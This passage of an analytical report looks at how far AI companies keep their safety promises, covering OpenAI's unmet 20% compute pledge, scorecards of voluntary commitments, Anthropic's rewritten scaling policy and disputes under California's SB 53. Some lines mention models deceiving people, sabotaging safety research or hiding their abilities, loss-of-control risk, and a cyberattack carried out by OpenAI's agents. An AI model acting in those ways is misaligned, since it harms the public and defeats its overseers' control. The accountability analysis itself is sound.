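| Racial bias in a hospital's language model | Left out | Safety | Ethics |
| Measuring a deployed chatbot's uncertainty about its answers | Arguable | Safety | Reliability |
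| Training a chatbot on human feedback so that it follows instructions better | Arguable | Safety | Arguable |

A company could therefore increase its safety share on one definition and reduce it on another by moving researchers from bias to biological weapons. Safetywashing is easiest in the last row, because customers pay for chatbots that follow instructions. Strauss and colleagues count training chatbots to do this as alignment, so some of the concentration on alignment that they found may be ordinary product development.

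Safety work is most fairly defined as work on the harm the company itself named. If a company justifies its research by the risk of losing control of AI, its papers on medical bias don't support that rationale, however valuable they are.

### What companies choose to publish

Suppose a company finishes 100 research projects in a year, of which 10 are about safety. It publishes 8 of those 10, but only 12 of the other 90, because the rest would help its competitors. Safety makes up 8 of its 20 publications, or 40%, four times its share of the projects. If the company does the same mix of research the next year but publishes 32 of the other projects, the figure falls to 8 out of 40, or 20%.

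This makes it hard to interpret the most direct comparison of the three leading companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The post's author used a Google model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from the titles alone how likely each item was to be about safety, then fitted a trend for each company.

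OpenAI's safety share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's had fallen steadily. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that people judging by current publications might rank it level with OpenAI.

The author also suggested a more innocent explanation for Anthropic's decline. Its safety research may have continued as before while the staff who build products such as the programming tool Claude Code had more to announce. The companies also publish different things. A paper in Google DeepMind's index is a smaller event than a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems choosier than Anthropic about what it posts. The author thought that, of the companies' figures, Google DeepMind's was probably the closest to how researchers spend their time.

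The numbers are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If half of a typical year's posts were about safety, the 95% margin of error on that share would be about 24 percentage points either way. OpenAI averaged only six posts a year. Comparing one year with the next therefore shows very little, though a fall that lasts several years is less likely to be chance.

Companies also hold back safety research, sometimes for good reasons. A paper explaining exactly how a company detects misuse could help people evade detection. Other reasons are less respectable. In an interview reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish about the risks of highly advanced AI. He also described growing influence by the company's communications and lobbying staff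 over what was appropriate to publish. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind had told the January count's author that it was getting harder to obtain resources or permission to publish. A publication count can't show whether a company's research is being held back in these ways or the company is doing less of it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Computing power, or compute, is harder for a company to fake than a blog post, since chips used for safety research can't serve customers at the same time. OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research on July 5, 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It would build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to have it work on the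 rest of the problem. The goal was to solve the main technical challenges in four years, and OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team lasted ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever, who was also on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never went back to work. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining 25 or so members.

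Explaining his resignation on X, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more chips in between. Its leaders routinely refused the team's requests, although the team was far below the promised level. In December 2023, the team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

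Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortages started. Five said that they got worse after the attempt to fire Altman, and some said that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get it compute. Another said that the shortages had existed from the beginning, in which case the boardroom conflict could not have caused them. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave an estimate of the shortfall in The New Yorker, in a passage that Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the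 point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that the company kept better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

Leike told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool." The company therefore benefited from announcing the team whether or not it delivered the promised compute, a weakness of any promise that outsiders can't check.

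### How 20% becomes less than 2%

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. The promise also covered compute secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's total was growing fast.

Suppose OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. A fifth of that is 20 units, or 5 units a year when spread evenly over four years. Once OpenAI has tripled its capacity to 300 units a year, the safety research gets

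5 ÷ 300 = 1.7% of the year's compute

OpenAI did grow about that fast. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives the company's capacity at the end of each year in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. The last two columns of this table show what the promise would amount to under two readings, using capacity at the end of 2023 as an approximation for July.

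| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | Growth since 2023 | Share owed if the promise was 5% of 2023 compute a year | Share owed if it was 20% of 2023 compute every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 1× | 5% | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 3× | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 9.5× | 0.5% | 2.1% |

The true shares may have fallen faster, because newer chips do more computing per watt. They would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Still, on the smaller reading, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could have supplied all the computing promised over four years in about eight days.

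### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

In July 2024 five senators sent OpenAI a list of questions, first asking whether it planned to honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company. The next day Sam Altman also described it as covering "the entire company", in a post that appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

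In its original announcement, OpenAI called the new Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised that team the full 20% of compute. However, it promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and it described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other risks. If OpenAI now counts those efforts towards the 20%, it has replaced its promise with an easier one.

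Kwon restated the promise without saying how many chip-hours OpenAI had used for superintelligence alignment so far. The senators made this omission easier by asking about "AI safety" in general and leaving out the words "secured to date". A better question would have quoted the 2023 announcement and asked for the number of chip-hours.

The 1% to 2% figure doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise either. The figure is a share of the company's total compute, but OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had in July 2023. Spreading the promised compute evenly over four years would have required about 5% of the total at first and a little over 3% by the end of the team's ten months, if capacity grew steadily. The team got perhaps a quarter to a half of that, rather than a tenth or a twentieth. Other teams may have used some compute for the same purpose. And if OpenAI meant to provide most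 of the compute in the fourth year, it has until July 2027.

That last defence is hard to believe. Executives who planned to deliver the compute later could have told the team so, but Murati reportedly answered that the promise had never been realistic. Most of Kahn's and The New Yorker's sources were anonymous, but their accounts agree with each other and with what Leike wrote under his own name. Most likely, OpenAI made a promise that most people understood as a fifth of its compute, had no plan to provide anything close to that, and later adopted a broader description that it could more easily meet. This is policy–practice decoupling, although the promise was worded so loosely that OpenAI could still meet it on paper.

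### Counting safety staff

Staff numbers have some of the same problems. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained. Those who left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and several researchers from the Superalignment team.

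Losing nearly half the staff in a few months is striking, but the count doesn't show how many people left OpenAI's other research teams over the same period or how many new safety researchers the company hired. Kokotajlo himself had been gone for four months. He also said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and Goldman pointed out that other employees, who would not be among the 16, worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models.

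A headcount also gives everyone equal weight. When Sutskever stopped working, the Superalignment team lost one of its roughly 25 people, but according to Kahn's sources it also lost its ability to argue for compute. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024 and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board that August. Either change could increase the safety staff's power, though neither would affect a headcount much.

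Reorganisations make a trend especially hard to follow. OpenAI disbanded another group, its AGI readiness team, later in 2024. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined but became more like a product company. If a company spreads a disbanded team's members across its product groups, the number of safety staff can stay the same while nobody remains responsible for the original problem. Working beside product engineers may also give those people more influence on what the company releases. Only the staff or internal records can show which happened.

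OpenAI seems to have changed what it counts as safety work. After Leike's resignation, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that they would put more weight on rigorous testing and empirical understanding, which Kahn read as a shift away from theoretical work on future systems. In 2026, The New Yorker's reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning work to prevent human extinction or something comparable. According to Tech Brew, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This one reply doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI does this work, but a company that warned in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction should be able to name the people working on the problem.

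Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of effort. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use was recently doubling about every month. A small safety team with a large budget for AI agents may now get more done than a larger team without one, so an outsider needs to know how the company divides both its compute and its staff.

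### What companies disclose now

Outsiders know much more about total compute than they did in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. It got nearly the same figure from OpenAI's disclosures about electrical power as from its reported spending on cloud computing. Epoch had to rely mainly on a memo from OpenAI to its investors for Anthropic's power capacity, which is less reliable because the two companies compete.

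These estimates combine research, development and the running of models for customers. They don't list safety separately, and an outsider can't work out its share from electricity use or cloud bills, because a chip uses much the same power whether it is testing a model for dangerous behaviour or making it better at programming.

Total spending helps to interpret a percentage. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent almost $10 billion, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If the company now gave 1% of that to safety research, it would be spending about $400 million a year, nearly as much as its entire compute bill three years earlier. The share spent on safety can therefore fall even as the amount of safety work increases greatly. The amount is a better guide if each new model needs roughly the same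 set of tests, but the share is a better guide if the dangers grow with the compute that goes into making models more capable.

Hiring data are less informative but easier to get. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone could track what share of openings are for safety roles. Postings show which roles a company says it wants to fill, but not whether it fills them, and a single posting may cover several hires. They would be most useful after a public promise. If a company announced a major new safety team but its safety openings did not increase over the following months, that would be an early sign that it might not keep the promise.

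Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public created a new kind of evidence. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty doesn't require the company to spend any particular amount on safety.

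*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from the filing, which include compute commitments of roughly $800 billion but no figure for safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal business. If so, the filing is biased in the opposite direction from a mission statement. Investors may regard safety research as an expense, whereas job applicants and regulators may want to see more of it, so comparing what a company tells each group is an easy way to look for exaggeration.

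No frontier AI company appears to publish a regular figure for the share of its compute, spending or staff that goes to safety. OpenAI's 20% was a promise, and the company has not published an account of how it used the compute. A useful disclosure would include the amount and percentage for a stated period, and the company's definition of safety work. Training on human feedback is the hardest to classify, since it can make a model both less harmful and easier to sell. A company that used 1% of its compute to study the control of future models and 15% to train current ones on human feedback could report a safety share of 1% or 16%, depending on whether it counted that training.

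## Scoring AI companies against their own pledges and safety frameworks

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute included a number. Most safety promises by AI companies don't, so anyone scoring a company on them must first decide what would count as keeping them. Companies also publish more detailed safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. But the companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them.

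### Turning a pledge into a score

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The three pages of commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and researching risks to society. They carry no penalties and set no minimum amount of work that a company must do to meet them.

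*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. A company gets the point if its public documents meet the indicator's criteria, and its score is its share of the 30 points. In the seventh commitment, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children, and each of these is an indicator. To get the point for empowering a trust and safety team, a company must publicly identify such a team, and its documents must show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

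OpenAI came first with 25 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4 (13%). The 16 companies averaged about 52%.

Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement. But about half of all the final scores were 1, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. A standard correction for this, Cohen's kappa, gives

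κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.51

which statisticians usually call moderate. For a typical company, the two scorers at first disagreed about seven of the 30 indicators, while only three points separated first place from fourth. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to be an accident of scoring, but the order of the top four could be. It also depends on the weights. If each commitment counted equally, instead of each indicator, Microsoft would pass Google by 74% to 72%.

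The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who had them could run a copy of the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's detailed table gives 23%, because it credits Palantir with all three points where the text gives it none.) A low score here is hard to interpret, since a company that describes its defences in detail may help attackers. But each of the three points went to at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible.

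The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Companies that made no audio or image models got these four points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published, leaving out leaks and press reports. This is fair because every company controls its own score, but it means the score measures disclosure, so a company that did the work privately got a 0. A company could also get a 1 while doing something that undercut the pledge. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research in a period that included the collapse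 of its Superalignment team. The evidence ends on December 31, 2024, so the scores don't cover how the companies have handled models released since.

Outsiders can directly test whether companies keep at least one of their commitments, which is to let outsiders report flaws. In February 2024 an independent researcher looked up how to report a problem with each company's models and sent test reports to see how the company would respond. The researcher found every company's press contact within minutes, but the average score for flaw reporting was about 11 out of 20. A company that listed an email address and answered its messages would have scored 17, enough for the top five.

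| Company | Points for outside reporting from Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 | Score in the February 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 0 of 2 | 20 of 20 |
| Google | 1 of 2 | 20 of 20 |
| Microsoft | 2 of 2 | 18 of 20 |
| Anthropic | 2 of 2 | 13 of 20 |
| OpenAI | 2 of 2 | 12 of 20 |
| Cohere | 0 of 2 | 12 of 20 |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company offered rewards for finding flaws and whether those rewards covered AI, while the trial tested whether a report got through and got an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have improved in the ten months between the two. Even so, in early 2024 it would have been easier to report a dangerous flaw to Nvidia, which Wang and colleagues scored at zero, than to OpenAI, which they gave full marks.

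A trial like this costs very little, and outsiders could repeat it every year, but few pledges are so easy to test. For example, outsiders can't send a company a dangerous model to see whether it keeps a pledge to stop training.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest current scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores into an overall score, where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

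| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
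| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Anthropic justifies its research mainly by pointing to the extreme risks of future AI, so its D+ for existential safety is more relevant to that rationale than its B+ for sharing information.

The experts judged companies against absolute standards rather than the companies' own promises, so Mistral could keep every promise it has made and still fail. Each expert also chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published all 480 scores with a reason for each.

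Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports two objections. The first is that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts are known to share its concerns. These views probably lower the grades, and they also affect what the index counts. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Another is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, which rewards companies for statements that require no action. It is less clear that the experts' views distort the ranking. Anthropic's leaders share many of their worries, but the experts still accused the company of undermining safety frameworks across the industry.

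The other objection comes from Mistral, which releases its model weights for anyone to download. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also release weights, got poor grades too, as they would if the index were biased against open models. Mistral has a point about safeguards such as watermarks, which a developer can't enforce once others are running its model. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has neither. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, because nobody can recall it afterwards.

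The institute acknowledges it can't verify what companies report and has to assume official documents are truthful. It also has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one. The survey helps a little with the second problem. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its answers that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", a detail a company would be unlikely to volunteer in a launch announcement.

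### Pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. By mid-2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

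Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first framework of its kind and was built on if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place, and if it couldn't have them ready in time, it would pause. The policy described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

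Version 3, released on February 24, 2026, removed that language. It lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves several of the hardest safeguards to the second list. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had been more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models come out before such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by the time the strictest safeguards became necessary, but they weren't. It also doubted that any company could put those safeguards in place alone, citing a RAND report that called the top standard for protecting model weights "currently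 not possible".

An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Williams and Freund argue both sides in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They disliked the new version at first but came to think that openly dropping a pledge is better than keeping one that the company wouldn't follow. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. It also added a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally.

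Williams and Freund, however, think that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would have attracted attention and might have pushed governments to act, while a report in which Anthropic says the risk is too high but justifies release anyway would not. Anthropic also removed an early warning. Under the old policy, it would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

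Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI lab worthless. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the old policy always had an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened the clause, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. But if the clause meant that Anthropic was never bound to pause, then the pledge had for years been weaker evidence than it seemed, and Anthropic, as Williams and Freund note, had failed to correct the impression that it was binding.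 If the pledge was binding, the company abandoned it before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep. In either case, outsiders would have been wrong to treat the pledge as proof that Anthropic would stop.

Anthropic has made its changes easy to follow. It lists four further versions of the policy by July 8, 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing what changed from the last. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal it has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to build a system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic marked this complete in October 2026, about three months early. Unlike most of the White House commitments, the goal was specific enough to fail, but Anthropic also wrote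 the report used to decide whether it had succeeded.

The companies' conduct since then has been more mixed than their pledges suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the industry had to slow down. On the same day, November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the release. The difference matters because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

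The delay is better evidence than a pledge because Anthropic actually gave something up, along with the model-building work of more than 100 employees it was moving to safety and security. It's hard to say how much it gave up, but its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors don't seem to have expected a large loss, though they may also have been reacting to other news. Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests and sometimes doesn't. Readers of its written policy could not have predicted which it would do that November.

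Scorers can at least avoid rewarding companies for rewriting their pledges by publishing two scores, one against the original pledges and one against the current ones. Suppose a company makes ten pledges. It keeps six, replaces three with easier ones that it then keeps, and breaks one. It scores 90% against its current pledges but only 60% against the originals. The difference would show how much of the higher score came from changing the pledges, and readers could then decide whether the company had a good reason to change them.

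### When a framework becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they are doing so. The law concerns catastrophic risks, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) summarises as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

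Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to notify law enforcement if harm is imminent. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic has recently been spending about $40 billion a year on compute, or $1 million every 13 minutes. For a company of its size, the publicity from a violation would therefore probably hurt more than the fine.

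New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits.

SB 53 addresses policy–practice decoupling by making it illegal for a company not to follow its own framework. It does very little about means–ends decoupling, because it leaves the content of the rules to the company, as Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out to Fortune. A company can therefore comply by following a framework that doesn't make anyone safer. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the law for giving the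 state no emergency powers to use if a catastrophe seems imminent.

Holding companies to their own pledges may encourage them to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal and policy groups critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, compares the two. The older document requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of danger, and it covers models used only inside the company. The new one doesn't require OpenAI to stop development and mostly concerns models released to the public. The old framework has OpenAI working with outside testers, while the new one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". If only the new document counts under SB 53, OpenAI can break its stronger promises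 without penalty. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

OpenAI had said that it would review the older framework at least once a year and would work out safeguards for critical-level models before it had one. By September 2026 it hadn't updated the framework for 17 months, and it had rated its GPT-6 Astra model critical for cyberattacks without having added those safeguards to the framework. It did take precautions with Astra, including pausing some training and testing, and in August it promised to update the framework, but it was working out the rules after it already had the model.

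### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and Sam Altman had said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that level required OpenAI to have safeguards against the model itself going wrong, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release.

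OpenAI replied that its framework didn't require the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, a model needs the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

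The dispute therefore turns on both what the framework means and what the model can do. If OpenAI didn't have the safeguards in place, the possible answers are:

| What triggers the safeguards | If the model lacks long-range autonomy | If the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk alone | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI broke its framework |
| High cybersecurity risk together with long-range autonomy | OpenAI kept to its framework | OpenAI broke its framework |

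OpenAI's defence works only if it is right on both points. On the first, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. On the second, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks independently.

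None of this proves that OpenAI broke the law. A company may honestly have meant the narrower rule and written it badly. But OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant and ran the tests that showed it didn't apply. Outsiders can check much less when one company does all three, and an explanation released with the model is less credible than one published before anybody knew how the model would score.

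California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The first page of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

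In September the Midas Project made a further complaint that is easier to check. In its new framework, OpenAI says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI assessed them under its Preparedness Framework, but that has no category for loss of control. The company again said it was confident it had complied. It might argue that it assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case the outcome would depend on whether OpenAI promised in the framework to publish them. Still, an outsider can check whether the tiers were published by reading the reports, without knowing what the models can do.

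### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Some of OpenAI's safety commitments are harder to rewrite because it made them to public officials in return for something it wanted. In October 2025 it converted its main business into a public benefit corporation, still under the control of its original nonprofit. To do so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and they secured 20 concessions. The main ones on safety are:

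- When directors of the corporation make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board oversees this work and can require changes, including a halt to a model's release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. At least one other director had to do the same within a year.
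- The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and must publish a report on its progress towards the mission every year.

Not For Private Gain reviewed each concession in September 2026, using public information. It rated OpenAI compliant on five of the 20 and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because there was no sign of a problem. It found three cases of potential noncompliance and one of partial compliance. Another was uncertain, and it was too early to judge the last two. The groups behind the report had opposed the restructuring, and Calvin was one of its five authors, so they had little reason to be generous, yet they found no definite breach. The bigger problem is that after almost a year of looking, they could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the concessions.

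The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This sworn testimony suggests that the committee is more than a formality. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or just asked for more routine tests.

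Other ratings depend on inference. The critics doubt that directors are putting the mission first, citing the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and the warning signs the company missed beforehand. A failure that serious is a reason to ask questions, but careful directors can also make mistakes, and the condition covers what they may consider, not how their decisions turn out. Showing a breach would require records of their discussions. The evidence on resources is more direct. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but there was no public sign that it had staff to help the committee, whose members are all part-time, oversee one of the world's largest AI developers.

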